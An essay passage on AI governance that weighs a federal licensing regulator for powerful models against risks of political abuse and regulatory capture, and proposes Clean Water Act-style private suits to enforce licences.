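Tallarita wrote in 2023 that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", in a passage that Fried and Reiter quote. People who share that view often conclude that the state must decide which models can be released. Under a licensing law, a developer would need a regulator's approval to release a model above a certain level of capability. Amodei argued in June for a federal agency of this kind, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block unsafe models.

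A licence would bind every developer in the country, so it would limit racing between developers better than any private organisation could. The regulator could demand records without first negotiating a contract. Its officials would answer to an elected government, which would give it more legitimacy than any private organisation.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries about the same link to elected government and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. TechCentral reports that the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, about a month before Hassabis published his plan, had shown that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. A president can use that power for safety, but also to punish a company or, by withholding it, to spare a favoured one.

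Regulators can also rely too much on the companies they regulate. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Private enforcement could make up for some of these weaknesses. Congress could copy the Clean Water Act and let qualified organisations sue over a licence breach when the regulator does nothing, perhaps after five days instead of the Act's 60. The rules on standing would still limit who could sue in federal court. NPR reported that the September accord signalled no government regulation for now, so such a law would have to wait for a change of policy in Washington. A developer could sign a contract with an outside organisation without waiting for such a law.
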